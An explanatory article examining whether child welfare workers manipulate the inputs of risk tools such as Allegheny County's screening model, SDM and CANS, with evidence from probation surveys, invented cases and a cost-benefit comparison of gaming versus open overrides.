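# Gaming the inputs of child welfare risk tools, and whether to withhold model details from the workers who use them

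## What are child welfare risk tools, and who puts data into them?

Child welfare risk tools are forms and statistical models that help government agencies decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate, what care a child needs and how much to pay foster parents. A tool condenses facts about the child and the family into a score or a risk level, which a worker considers when making one of these decisions. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) cites an estimate that about a third of children in the United States have some contact with the child protection system before they turn 18.

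The workers who act on a score often supply part of the data behind it. A worker who has already made up their mind about a family could enter or omit information to get a score that supports their view. Partly for that reason, some agencies have told frontline staff little about how their models work. Whether the worry is justified, and whether secrecy is a sensible response, depends first on who enters which data and when.

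### From the phone call to the screening decision

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents, has used a predictive model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) at its child abuse hotline since August 2016. The county's Department of Human Services has published enough about the tool for an outsider to follow a report through the system.

Suppose a teacher reports that two siblings, aged 9 and 13, have been coming to school hungry for weeks. The report and the people recorded on it make up a referral, which state staff classify first. If the allegation meets the legal definition of abuse, the referral falls under Child Protective Services (CPS) and the county must investigate. Neglect, truancy and parental drug use fall under General Protective Services (GPS). The county may screen a GPS referral in (send it for investigation) or screen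 it out (close it without one). The siblings' referral is a GPS referral, as most are. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) puts the GPS share at about 82 percent in the period after the tool (AFST) was introduced. The county uses the AFST score only in GPS decisions.

A call screener at the county hotline now builds the record, noting the allegations and the people involved, checking these with the teacher and against official records, and adding other relevant members of the household. The screener also looks up the names in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from 21 sources, including child protection, publicly funded mental health care and the county jail. Once the record is complete, the screener clicks to produce the score. A typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes, according to the Allegheny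 County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), and staff must run the AFST before they finalise a decision.

A supervisor decides whether to screen the siblings in, using the caller's account, the score and the screener's recommendation, and may depart from both the score and the recommendation. If the supervisor screens them in, an investigator from a regional office, who never sees the score, visits the home and talks to teachers and relatives. The investigator and a second supervisor then decide whether to open a case for services, but only a court can order a removal.

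Before August 2016, screeners did much the same work without the score. They could open the same databases, but the county gave them little guidance on how to weigh what they found and could not check whether they had looked, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. Two of them, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped build the AFST, so this is partly an insider's account. When the developers scored old referrals, they found that staff had screened out about one in four of the children whom the model rated at highest risk. Staff had also screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases, and only 1 percent of those investigations led to a foster placement within two years.

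### Forms that workers fill in, and models that run on stored records

In a scored assessment, a worker rates a list of items by hand and a fixed rule turns the ratings into a score or a level. Structured Decision Making (SDM) is the most widespread family of these assessments. About two thirds of US states use a version of the SDM risk tool, according to an April 2024 research summary from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The arithmetic can be done on paper. On one California SDM form, the answers add up to a neglect score: 0 to 2 points is low risk, 3 to 5 is moderate, 6 to 8 is high, and 9 or more is very high. A separate scale covers abuse. A worker who thinks the result misjudges the household may openly override it by giving a reason, but that form only allows the risk level to be raised.

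Other SDM forms are used earlier. Kentucky uses one at intake, according to the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, adopted in October 2026. Staff pre-screen the report and record the allegations, the software produces a recommendation, and a final decision follows after a step for "consultative decisions". Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) is instead a scored assessment of what a child needs. Some agencies also use it to set payments to foster parents, so a worker's ratings can affect the amount paid.

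A predictive risk model drops most of the questionnaire and scores each new referral mostly from records the government already holds. To build one, developers take several years of old referrals and use a statistical procedure to find which recorded facts were associated with what later happened to the children. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, note that agencies have used checklists such as SDM for decades, while predictive models have spread since about 2015.

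Defenders of the models argue that forms have to be short, often rely on subjective items, and are easy to fill out incorrectly. They also cite a comparison from California, where 74.9 percent of the children whom a predictive model placed in the top 7 percent for risk went into foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of an equally large group rated highest on the SDM scale. However, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, which cites these figures, runs a predictive model itself, and Putnam-Hornstein led the comparison.

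### How the AFST arrives at a number from 1 to 20

A feature is a piece of data that a model uses. Its weight is the number that fixes how far that piece of data moves the score, and in which direction. One AFST feature is the number of months a parent spent in the county jail over the past year. Another equals 1 if the child has a neglect allegation on the current referral and 0 otherwise. An odder one equals 1 if the referral came in during the morning. The model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

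total = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂₆x₁₂₆

Here the x's are the features, the w's are the weights, and w₀ is a constant. A larger total means a higher predicted risk.

Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* how they chose the 126 features in Version 2 of the tool. They started with 451 candidate variables and 45,801 records, from 2010 to 2014, of children whose referrals the county had investigated. They fitted the model on 70 percent of the records and tested it on the rest. Their method, LASSO, penalises large weights, so weak predictors end up with a weight of zero and drop out. Two more complex methods did about equally well on the test records, but the team preferred LASSO partly because a list of weights is easier to install and debug.

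The model predicts how likely a court is to remove a child from home within two years if the county screens the referral in. It makes a separate prediction for each child on the referral, which the software converts into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers five percent of the children in the referral data, so a 20 means that a child's predicted risk is in the top five percent. Among test referrals with a child at 20, about 55 percent led to a placement within two years. In pairs of children where a court later removed only one, the model ranked that child as higher risk about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

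The screener sees only the highest score among the children in a referral. If a 9-year-old scores 12 and a 13-year-old scores 16, the screen shows 16.

Removal is a court's decision and an imperfect measure of harm, so the developers also compared the scores with hospital records. The odds of a later hospital visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after other referrals, which is some evidence that the model picks up more than the agency's habits. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* now describes the score rather loosely, as an estimate of "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years", whereas the published versions of the tool predict removal.

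### Versions and protocols

Version 1, which ran from August 2016 to November 2018, contained two models. One predicted removal, and the other predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county screened the referral out. The screener saw the highest score across both models and all the children. Children in custody disputes attract repeated calls, so they could score high on the second model for reasons that had little to do with serious abuse. Predicting new reports also tended to overrepresent Black children, because racial disproportion is greatest at the reporting stage.

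Version 2 kept only the removal model. The developers dropped public benefits data and most behavioural health fields because the underlying definitions had changed, and they added birth records and the allegations on the current referral. The county had originally left the allegations out because it thought screeners could weigh them without help but needed help with longer-term risk. It added them because call screening staff asked for the change and had more confidence in a score that included allegations. As a result, the model used more of the information that screeners record themselves.

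Most sources date the switch to November 2018, though Allegheny County gives December on an overview page. Rittenhouse and colleagues report another update in January 2019, after the available data changed, and treat Version 3 as in place from July 2019.

At both ends of the scale the county attaches a default decision to the score, which it calls a protocol. The limits have moved over time:

| Period | Default: screen in | Default: screen out |
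|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 | Removal score of 18 or more ("mandatory screen-in") | None |
| November 2018 to October 2019 | Score of 18 to 20 and a child under 16 | Score of 10 or less and every child 12 or older |
| From October 2019 | Score of 18 to 20 and a child under 16 | Score of 12 or less and every child 7 or older |

When a protocol applies, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol" and no number. Under the 2018 limits, the high-risk protocol applied to about 24 percent of referrals and the low-risk protocol to 4 percent. For the other 72 percent, staff saw the number on a coloured bar and got no recommendation. If the siblings' top score had been 12, the 2018 limits would have left the decision open, while the wider limits of October 2019 would have set it to screen out.

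The last row of the table matches what the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described as current practice in April 2024. At the end of October 2026, the department's web page presented the AFST as in use but gave no version number or limits. The rules may have changed between those dates.

The "mandatory" category was never truly mandatory, because supervisors can override the defaults and regularly do, though they must give a written justification if they screen out a high-risk referral. Between December 2016 and November 2018, the county investigated only 61 percent of the referrals in this category. The score still seems to affect decisions. In its second-phase evaluation, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that after the AFST and its policies were introduced, staff investigated lower-risk children less often and higher-risk children substantially more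 often, while the overall rate of investigation for GPS referrals rose by just 2 percentage points. Scores in the middle may have little effect. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded the ones in between.

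### Where agencies use predictive models, and where they have dropped them

In 2022 Stapleton and colleagues listed seven states where at least one agency was using or deploying a predictive model: Pennsylvania, New York, Florida, Washington, Oregon, Colorado and California. Oregon's Department of Human Services halted its tool after critics raised concerns about its effect on Black families, and California's Department of Social Services abandoned plans for one, partly because of concerns about racial equity. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite press reports from 2022 for both decisions. Agencies have also dropped many models built by private companies because of high error rates and because the companies would not open them to inspection.

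Counties have been more likely than states to keep using these tools. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services said in its April 2024 summary that Los Angeles County in California and Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas counties in Colorado use similar decision aids. Allegheny County was still using the AFST in late 2026.

### What the worker enters and what the database supplies

The worker chooses almost every answer on an SDM or CANS form, though they may consult a file to answer an item.

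The AFST needs much less typing than SDM. In its 2019 answers, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says the AFST produces a score without SDM's reliance on manual data entry. That is true for family history. Earlier referrals and findings, past foster placements, time in jail or on juvenile probation, and birth certificate details all come from databases, and a screener cannot change the score by hand.

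The screener records which allegations the caller made, who belongs on the referral, and whether each person is a victim, another child, a parent or an alleged perpetrator. Some features in the list that Vaithianathan and colleagues published depend only on these entries, such as whether there is a single victim or whether the referral lacks a perpetrator. The entries also determine whose history the software retrieves. For example, "Months in jail, parents" comes from jail records, but it depends on whom the screener lists as a parent.

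Past workers created the stored records too. A screener recorded the earlier allegation, and an investigator judged whether it was founded. The records also have gaps that no current worker controls. Pennsylvania's rules require unfounded reports to be removed from the case system after one year and 120 days, and the model cannot use them after that. If the Data Warehouse holds the same person under two identification numbers, the score can miss the records under the second. If the county has no information on anyone in the referral beyond details such as age, gender and address, the AFST gives no score. This happened with about 10 percent of referrals in April 2017. For those families, the screener and the supervisor decide as they did before 2016.

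## What counts as gaming, and what does not?

A worker's entry can move a score without any gaming. A screener who records a father with a jail history may raise the score, and if the father belongs on the referral she has simply done her job. A worker games a tool only when three things are true at once:

1. She believes that the entry affects the output.
2. She chooses the entry for that reason.
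3. The entry, or the omission, departs from the agency's rules for recording the case.

A screener who leaves out a grandmother in the hope of a lower score has tried to game the tool, even if she is wrong that the grandmother's history affects the score. The second condition is the hardest to prove because it concerns motive. Two screeners can leave the same field blank, one to get a low score and the other because she ran out of time, and their records will look identical. The third condition makes gaming depend on local rules, so the same entry may be gaming in one county and correct practice in another.

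Legal scholars have defined gaming without reference to recording rules. In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) define it as "a purposeful change in order to alter the algorithm's estimates" without changing the thing being estimated. By this definition, strapping a fitness tracker to a dog to improve a health score is gaming, but taking up exercise for the same purpose is not. They use the word neutrally, allowing that the motive may be noble, and exclude accidents and confusion. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) use it only for socially undesirable behaviour that gets people outcomes they do not merit, so a person who uses knowledge of an algorithm to escape an unjustified decision is not gaming.

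Under the three conditions, a caseworker who falsifies a form for a child's sake has gamed it, whether or not she was right to do so. If the definition depended on whether she was right, an agency could not count cases of gaming until everyone agreed on which families deserved what.

Both pairs of scholars are also concerned with people whom an algorithm scores, whereas a child welfare worker enters data about somebody else. Other parties can act strategically too. A parent in a custody dispute may exaggerate when reporting the other parent, and a family may avoid a public clinic to avoid leaving a record. Organisations also do this. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) discusses "upcoding" by US health insurers, whose government payments depend on the diagnoses they report for their members. Cofone and Strandburg add that decision-makers may cite the risk of gaming to hide their own failures.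 But "gaming" here means gaming by frontline workers, because they are the people an agency guards against when it withholds model details from its staff.

### Conduct that resembles gaming

A supervisor who overrides Allegheny County's high-risk protocol to screen out a referral disagrees with the tool openly and leaves its inputs unchanged. The county can count these overrides, read the reasons for them and look up what later happened to the children. If a screener instead altered the inputs until the score fell, the file would show a low score and a matching decision, so the gaming would look like compliance.

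Honest errors fail the second condition, however much they distort the score. So does plain carelessness.

Correcting a wrong record does not meet the third condition. Suppose the database has merged two men with the same name, and the screener removes the stranger's jail history from the record of the child's father. She knows that the score will drop and may be glad of it, but the rules require an accurate record. The case is less clear if she fixes only the mistakes that push the score in a direction she dislikes. Each correction is proper, but if the rules tell her to fix every error she notices, knowingly leaving the others in place for the sake of the score is gaming.

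Workers may also experiment with a tool out of curiosity, which is not gaming. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which Allegheny call screeners, who had received little information about the AFST, played a collaborative "game" to learn more about it. A worker who changes an entry to see how the score responds is not gaming the tool either, provided that she then restores the true entry, though an agency might still forbid this. She is gaming it if she keeps whichever entry gives the score she prefers.

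Finally, a worker can skip the tool, or complete it and ignore the result. For *Misalignment in supervision*, Viglione, Rudes and Taxman (2015) observed and interviewed officers in two adult probation settings. The officers overwhelmingly filled in the risk and needs assessment but rarely linked its scores to key decisions about the people they supervised. Ignoring a score requires no false entry and removes most of the reason to make one. *Algorithms in practice* (Christin, 2017), which compares courts with web newsrooms, likewise lists foot-dragging, gaming and open critique as separate ways in which staff limit an algorithm's effect on their work.

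### Older than machine learning

Workers bent categories long before they had predictive models. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for teachers, police officers, social workers and other public employees who deal with citizens directly and have wide discretion over what those citizens get. He argued that managers cannot eliminate this discretion, because many situations are too complicated for a fixed format and because the public wants compassion from its agencies as well as impartiality. He also thought that managers want results that match the agency's objectives, while workers, who have too many cases and too little time, want to get through them safely, in their own way and with their autonomy intact.

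One of Lipsky's examples fits the three conditions closely. The US Veterans Administration once barred its hospitals from treating outpatients, except those who needed care, such as blood tests, before an expected admission. Very few of the patients on the pre-admission lists were ever admitted. Lipsky infers that doctors were listing outpatients as future inpatients in order to treat them. When the administration began to permit outpatient care, one hospital's new programme received 148 patients in five months, while its pre-admission list fell from 122 to 73. Fifty-one patients transferred directly from the old list to the new programme. The doctors had known that the pre-admission category would let them treat these patients, used it for that purpose and recorded an expectation that they did not hold. Much of the misrecording seems to have stopped once they could treat outpatients openly.

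Probation is a closer comparison, because officers there complete standard assessments that are supposed to guide how strictly they supervise each person. *Practitioner Compliance With Risk/Needs Assessment Tools* (Miller and Maloney, 2013) used a national survey of frontline community corrections staff in the United States. Among respondents whose jobs required them to complete a tool and base decisions on it, the study statistically grouped those with similar answers. About half completed the tool carefully and honestly and tended to follow it. The rest filled it in but often made decisions that departed from it, and in some cases they manipulated the information in it. Belief in the tools, agency monitoring and training, and a sense that the agency treated its staff fairly may help explain who complied.

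Schaefer and Williamson (2018), in *Probation and Parole Officers' Compliance With Case Management Tools*, surveyed Australian staff about the same kinds of conduct and received 75 responses. The results, as Colorado Probation's 2018 brief on the study gives them, keep apart three things that are easy to lump together:

| What staff said they had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Minimised, exaggerated or manipulated assessment information | 25% |
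| Completed assessments carelessly | About 33% |
| Decided more strictly or more leniently than the tool recommended | Over 50% |

Manipulation was the least common of the three but not rare, with about a quarter of the 75 volunteers reporting it. That is only about 19 people, however, and their behaviour was self-reported. The first row also records what they did to the information but not why, so it may include conduct that fails the second condition.

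Strain seems to affect how officers use the tools. Emotionally exhausted officers were 2.5 times as likely to use them improperly, while a feeling of personal accomplishment nearly halved the odds of manipulating data. But that feeling also made officers more likely to decide what a person needed without consulting the assessment, so confident staff may bypass a tool rather than tamper with it.

These surveys make it plausible that some child welfare workers game scored assessments such as SDM and CANS, where workers supply most of the answers. They are weaker evidence of gaming in the AFST, because screeners supply only a few of its inputs.

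### Self-serving and corrective gaming

Some gaming serves the worker, and few people defend it. She may want to avoid another investigation, an argument with a supervisor, or the paperwork that comes with an override. Lipsky gives an example from policing, where departments judged by their crime figures could reduce "serious crime" by recording burglaries as larcenies.

Corrective gaming is gaming by a worker who thinks the score is wrong for this child. People disagree about it much more, partly because "wrong" can mean several things. The worker may know that an input is false, in which case she can correct the record and needn't game anything. She may know something the model has no field for, such as a grandmother who moved in last week and now does the cooking. Or she may object to what the model counts against a family, such as a parent's old jail term. A high score describes children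 with similar records, many of whom will be safe, so it isn't wrong merely because this child turns out to be safe.

Workers who manipulate a tool in this way often have respectable reasons. In *Negotiated Risk*, Hannah-Moffat, Maurutto and Turnbull (2009) interviewed 71 criminal justice professionals and found that these workers used their discretion to soften what they saw as the discriminatory effects of risk assessments. The public sometimes approves, too. New York's mandatory life sentences for drug dealers once also applied to addicts who occasionally sold a dose of their methadone. Richard Kuh, a district attorney, began charging these addicts with lesser crimes than they had committed, and Lipsky reports that editorials praised him for it.

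Workers can also use the same freedom to act on prejudice. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority tried to integrate its housing projects racially by requiring staff to offer each applicant places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy ratios. Many employees objected to sending people to projects where they did not want to live, and worried especially about the elderly, poor white tenants they had traditionally favoured. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, while other people's files went missing. Some project managers failed to report vacancies. These employees, too, presumably thought they were correcting a bad rule.

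The main problem with corrective gaming is secrecy. Brayne and Christin found that staff in policing and the courts resisted predictive algorithms by dragging their feet and obscuring data. They argue that the technology moves discretion into less visible, and so less accountable, parts of the organisation. A supervisor cannot question a judgement she does not know about. In child welfare, a later model may also use the false entry as part of the family's history.

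How far this counts against the worker depends on whether she could have disagreed with the result openly. In Allegheny County a supervisor can depart from any score, so a screener who thinks the number is wrong can argue for a different decision. The California SDM form described earlier lets workers raise a risk level by override but never lower it. A worker there who thinks the form overstates the danger has no honest way to get a lower level, so the case for quietly changing an answer is stronger, though doing so still puts a false statement in the family's file.

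### Four invented cases

The people and events in these four cases are made up.

A screener takes a report about a six-year-old whose father has served time in the county jail, moved away four years ago, and has had no contact since. The screener leaves the father off because she believes that listing him would raise the score. If the agency's rules tell her to record every living parent, she has gamed the tool, with a corrective motive. If they tell her to record only people who live with the child or help care for them, leaving him off is correct, even though she did it to keep the score down. If the agency has no clear rule, nobody can say whether she gamed the tool.

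In the second case, a caller says that a mother left two young children alone for an evening. The hotline's list offers a mild allegation about supervision and a more serious one about neglect, and a reasonable screener could pick either. The screener picks the milder one because he expects it to produce a lower score. Bambauer and Zarsky's definition would probably cover him if it extended to workers. Under the three conditions, the answer depends on the agency's rules. If the rules require the best description and he thinks the serious label fits better, he has gamed the tool. If he finds the two equally good and the rules contain no tie-breaker, he has acted strategically within them. The three-condition definition therefore does not count some deliberate steering of scores as gaming. An agency that wants to prevent such steering can add a tie-breaker to its rules.

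The third screener is convinced that a toddler is in danger. The tool gives a score of 17, and the county investigates by default at 18 or above. She adds an uncle with a long record, who lives across town and has no part in the child's care, runs the tool again and gets an 18. County rules limit the referral to the household and people involved in the allegation, so all three conditions hold. Her motive is as protective as that of the screener who left out the father, but this time the change burdens the family with an investigation. She could instead have openly recommended an investigation at 17. If she had learned between the two runs that the uncle had just moved in, adding him would have been a proper correction, but a log of her keystrokes would look the same.

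In the last case, which involves CANS, a foster mother tells a caseworker that she can't keep a ten-year-old boy if her payment falls. His notes describe moderate sleep problems and occasional outbursts, but the caseworker rates both as severe to keep the payment up and let the boy stay. This is gaming, and it is partly self-serving because it saves the caseworker the work of finding him another home. She also objects to the payment that an honest score would bring, but the gaming isn't quite corrective, because she doesn't think that score would misdescribe him. The inflated ratings will also mislead anyone who uses them to plan his care, by making him seem more troubled than he is.

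## How could a worker move a score, and when would it pay?

A call screener can change an AFST score through whom she lists on the referral, the role she gives each person and, since late 2018, the type of allegation she selects.

### People and roles

Each child's score draws on the records of everyone listed on the referral, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), so adding a person adds that person's history. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 call screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County. One screener described a mother with no agency history whose report became an automatic screen-in once the father was added. The screener attributed this to his having children with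 other people who had long histories with the agency. Adding him was legitimate if he belonged on the referral, but it changed the default decision.

The role matters because the model has different features for different roles. In the list that Vaithianathan and colleagues published for Version 2, county jail records count as follows:

| Adult's role on the referral | Jail records that can move the score |
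|---|---|
| Alleged perpetrator | Any past stay, and time in jail over the past year |
| Parent | Time in jail over the past year and the past three years |
| Other | Whether the person is in jail now |

The model thus counts the jail record of a man released five years ago if the screener lists him as the alleged perpetrator, but not if she lists him only as a parent. The hypothetical screener who left a father off the referral because of his time in jail may have gained nothing by it.

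Leaving someone out can also change several features at once, and some of these changes may raise the score while others lower it. If the screener removes the only alleged perpetrator, she turns on a feature that marks referrals without one, and a similar feature marks referrals without a parent. The software enters a zero for missing data, which is often the value a clean record would produce, although many groups of features include a separate flag for missing data.

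The screener's choice of alleged victims can also affect the score, because one feature is whether the child being scored is an alleged victim. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), the American Civil Liberties Union's audit of the AFST, quotes county documentation that calls the labelling of victims "somewhat arbitrary", because staff have to assess all the children anyway. When two labels are equally defensible, a screener can choose the one that suits her without writing anything false.

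### Allegation type

In training, the county correctly told staff that the Version 1 score used no information about the current allegation. Version 2 has features for 14 categories of allegation, including neglect, truancy, caregiver substance abuse and conflict between parent and child. The caller describes what happened, and the screener decides which categories fit.

Kawakami and colleagues describe this as one of the few ways screeners' own interpretation can influence the score. They watched a screener, who had said that allegations made no difference, rerun the tool on a case with an earlier truancy allegation. The new referral added caregiver substance abuse and neglect, and the score went up. Because both categories were added at once, the episode can't show how much either contributed to the increase.

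Each of these features applies to one child. If a screener picks a milder category for a toddler, she changes the toddler's total but may not change his teenage sister's.

### Which way the weights point

The county publishes the names of the features but offers their weights only on request. The methodology reports for both versions therefore show which features can change a score, but not whether they raise or lower it.

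Kawakami and colleagues report the direction of some weights. The numbers of victims, parents and alleged perpetrators have positive weights, so listing more of them raises the total. The number of children the screener has not marked as victims has a negative weight. A ten-year-old brother would therefore raise the total if the screener marked him as a second victim, but lower it if he were listed only as another child in the home. The negative weight means that among old referrals that were otherwise alike, those with more such children led to removal less often, not that the children protect anyone.

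The negative weight may no longer apply. The children's age groups that Kawakami and colleagues mention match the features in Version 1. Version 2 dropped those features and kept two narrower ones, one for referrals with exactly three other children and one for other children under one year old. Its methodology does not show whether the weight on either is positive or negative.

The ACLU's auditors obtained the tool's weights from the county, along with data from early 2021, when an updated Version 2 was in use. They compared people whose features were identical except for whether the alleged perpetrator had a record of behavioural health care. Scores were 0 to 3 points higher when there was such a record. The difference varies partly because each score covers a range of predicted risks, so the same increase in predicted risk may raise one child's score and leave another's unchanged. An increase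 of up to 3 points could move a referral from 17 to 18, where the high-risk protocol begins, but could not move one from 10 to 18.

Workers can't reliably use common sense to predict how the other inputs affect a score. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that the effect of a service record depends on who received the service, what kind it was, how recent it was, and how long it lasted. In Version 1, public benefits were associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families. A screener who assumed that more contact with government always meant a higher score would sometimes have moved the score in the wrong direction.

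### One number for the whole family

The screen shows only the highest score among the children, so an edit matters only if it changes that score. The ACLU's auditors imagine a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The five-year-old is the only alleged victim, yet the referral falls under the high-risk protocol because of the 15-year-old's score. A screener could halve the five-year-old's score without changing the score shown. If she left the 15-year-old off the referral and the other scores stayed the same, the top score would drop from 18 to 10 and an investigation would no longer be the default.

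Raising the displayed score is generally easier than lowering it, because a single child above the threshold triggers the high-risk protocol, while a screener who wants to avoid the protocol has to get every child below the threshold. Removing an adult from the referral may achieve this in one step, since an adult's records can count towards the score of each child on the referral.

A screener can also change the default through the protocols' age limits. Under the October 2019 limits, listing a four-year-old cousin would cancel the default screen-out, whatever the scores were.

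Listing more people on a referral also affects some families more than others. A referral with more people is more likely to include someone with a jail or juvenile probation record. Among referrals with five or more people in the test data, the auditors found that the high-risk protocol would have applied to 47.4 percent of those involving a Black household and 30 percent of the others. A screener who lists every relative she can find may therefore widen a racial gap without meaning to influence the score.

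### A worked example

The weights and the threshold in this example are invented. The AFST is a form of logistic regression, so the total it computes for each child is the log-odds of removal. This is the natural logarithm of the chance that a court removes the child, divided by the chance that it does not. A total L converts to a probability p as follows:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Suppose a child's total is −2.0, and the agency investigates by default when predicted risk reaches 30 percent. The screener can add an adult with a jail record, which raises the total by 0.9, and choose a more serious allegation type, which raises it by 0.4.

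| What the screener enters | Log-odds | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original entries | −2.0 | 12% |
| More serious allegation only | −1.6 | 17% |
| Additional adult only | −1.1 | 25% |
| Both | −0.7 | 33% |

Neither change alone moves the score across the threshold, but the two together do. The more serious allegation has the same weight in both cases, but it adds 5 percentage points for the original family and 8 once the adult is on the referral. The family's starting score matters even more. For a child with a total of −4.0, both changes together would raise the risk only from about 2 percent to 6 percent.

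Suppose the screener also lists a half-brother who is not an alleged victim, and each such child lowers the total by 0.3. The first child's total falls from −0.7 to −1.0 and the risk to 27 percent, back under the threshold. But the half-brother also gets his own prediction. If his risk is 35 percent, the referral is still over the threshold, because the higher result counts.

To do any of this reliably, a screener would need to know roughly what the family's starting score was, how much each change would move it, and where the threshold was.

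### Why a checklist is easier to steer

A worker filling in a paper checklist can see how her answers determine the risk level. Like the AFST, a checklist works by addition, but it has few items, each is worth a whole number of points, and the instructions give the cut-offs. On the California SDM neglect scale described earlier, one more point moves a family with a score of 5 from moderate to high risk, and the worker can add up the points before she answers the last question.

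Simpler rules would be even easier to manipulate. When the AFST's developers built Version 1, they compared it with several rules of thumb. One flagged any referral that included a child under seven and at least one person who had been the subject of another referral in the past year. If a referral already included a young child, a screener could trigger this rule just by adding one recently reported relative.

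The rule was also a worse predictor. It flagged 13 percent of referrals, and 14 percent of those led to a placement within two years. When the model flagged the same number, 31 percent did. The developers later found that their tests had overstated Version 1's accuracy, because siblings could appear in both the training and test data, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, using many features seems to have improved prediction as well as making any single entry less decisive.

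### When gaming beats an open override

Being able to move a score doesn't give a worker a reason to do so. Suppose she wants a particular decision about a family. Let B be the value she places on getting it, and g the amount by which gaming would raise her chances. Gaming takes effort e, and there is a probability c that someone catches her and imposes a penalty P. It is better than doing nothing if:

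gB > e + cP

She may also be able to disagree openly. If an override raises her chances by v and costs her k in paperwork and awkward conversations, gaming is the better choice only if:

gB − e − cP > vB − k

When both routes are equally likely to work, this reduces to k > e + cP, which means the open override has to be a greater burden to her than the effort and risk of gaming.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker would do 60 minutes of tedious work to get the decision she wants. Gaming the score takes 2 minutes, raises her chances by 40 percentage points, and carries a 5 percent risk of a reprimand that she would do 300 minutes of the same work to avoid. Her expected net gain is 24 − 2 − 15 = 7 minutes. An override takes 15 minutes and raises her chances by 80 points, for an expected net gain of 48 − 15 = 33 minutes, so she chooses the override.

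If the agency then adds so many forms that an override takes 45 minutes, the override's net gain falls to 3 and gaming becomes the better choice. Gaming is also the better choice if the agency abolishes overrides. But if the risk of detection doubles to 10 percent, gaming brings her a net loss, and she will not do it under any of these arrangements.

Few workers do such arithmetic, and many would refuse to falsify a record whatever they stood to gain. The comparison can help identify where the temptation is greatest, but not how many workers give in to it. Lipsky's hospital doctors roughly fit the pattern, since they seem to have misrecorded much less once they had an open alternative.

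### Overrides at the Allegheny hotline

In Allegheny County, workers who disagree with a score can often override it openly. Staff screened out about 39 percent of the "mandatory" referrals under Version 1, and 37 percent in the first full year. Kawakami and colleagues describe a case in which a high score seemed to come mainly from including the child's father by mistake. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. The workers saw no other immediate danger, so they overrode the score.

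Pushing a referral into the "mandatory" category also had a limited effect. The county investigated 47 percent of referrals in the "high" category just below it, 14 percentage points fewer than in the "mandatory" category. If the label alone caused that difference, moving a referral from "high" to "mandatory" would have changed the decision about one time in seven. This estimate is rough because the families in the two categories also differed in other ways.

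The county reviews the supervisor's written reason for an override, and the workers whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed found the process tedious. Some also felt pressure not to override too often. Only a supervisor can override a protocol, so a screener has most to gain from gaming the score when she expects the supervisor to defer to it. The large majority of referrals fall under neither protocol, so they have no default to override, and a screener would move the score only to strengthen her argument.

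Omissions that lower a score are probably harder to detect than additions that raise one. The county stores every run of the tool with all its inputs, so in either case an analyst could compare a screener's first run with her last. If the screener adds an uncle who has nothing to do with the children, an investigation may also reveal that. But if she leaves out a violent boyfriend and the county screens the referral out, nobody visits the home, which may leave a child in danger.

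In 2019 the county's Department of Human Services said its default decisions had produced only "minimal additional concurrence with the model" among screening staff, and that it was considering a stronger approach for very high and very low scores. It explained that many children in the "mandatory" group were older, and that the allegations about them did not feel like abuse or neglect to the staff. The model rated these children as high-risk because of their long histories with the agency, and hospital data confirmed that they faced a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm. The county may therefore have been right about the danger to these teenagers. But making overrides harder without changing screeners' minds would have given them more reason to alter the inputs, and some of the extra agreement with the model might have been false.

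These override rates come from Version 1 and may not hold for later versions. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports that screeners' decisions follow predicted risk more closely than they did before the tool, although staff treat the tool as additional information, not a replacement for their judgement. A worker can gain more by moving the score when decisions follow it closely.

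### When the output is final

If nobody can override a tool's output, a worker who thinks it is wrong must either accept it or change an answer. Gaming is worthwhile when the expected gain outweighs the effort and the risk of getting caught. With an override that can only raise the risk level, like the one on the California SDM form, only workers who want a lower level still face this choice.

CANS can leave workers with almost no way to override its score. Saxena and colleagues argue in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) that tools like CANS limit workers' use of their own expertise. Where the score also sets the foster payment, a caseworker who thinks the payment is too low may have no direct way to change it, but she can change one of her own ratings in seconds. A reviewer who suspected she had inflated a rating would have to show that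 a child's sleep problems were moderate and not severe, which is much harder than proving a fact such as that an uncle lives across town.

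## Do workers change their answers on scored assessments?

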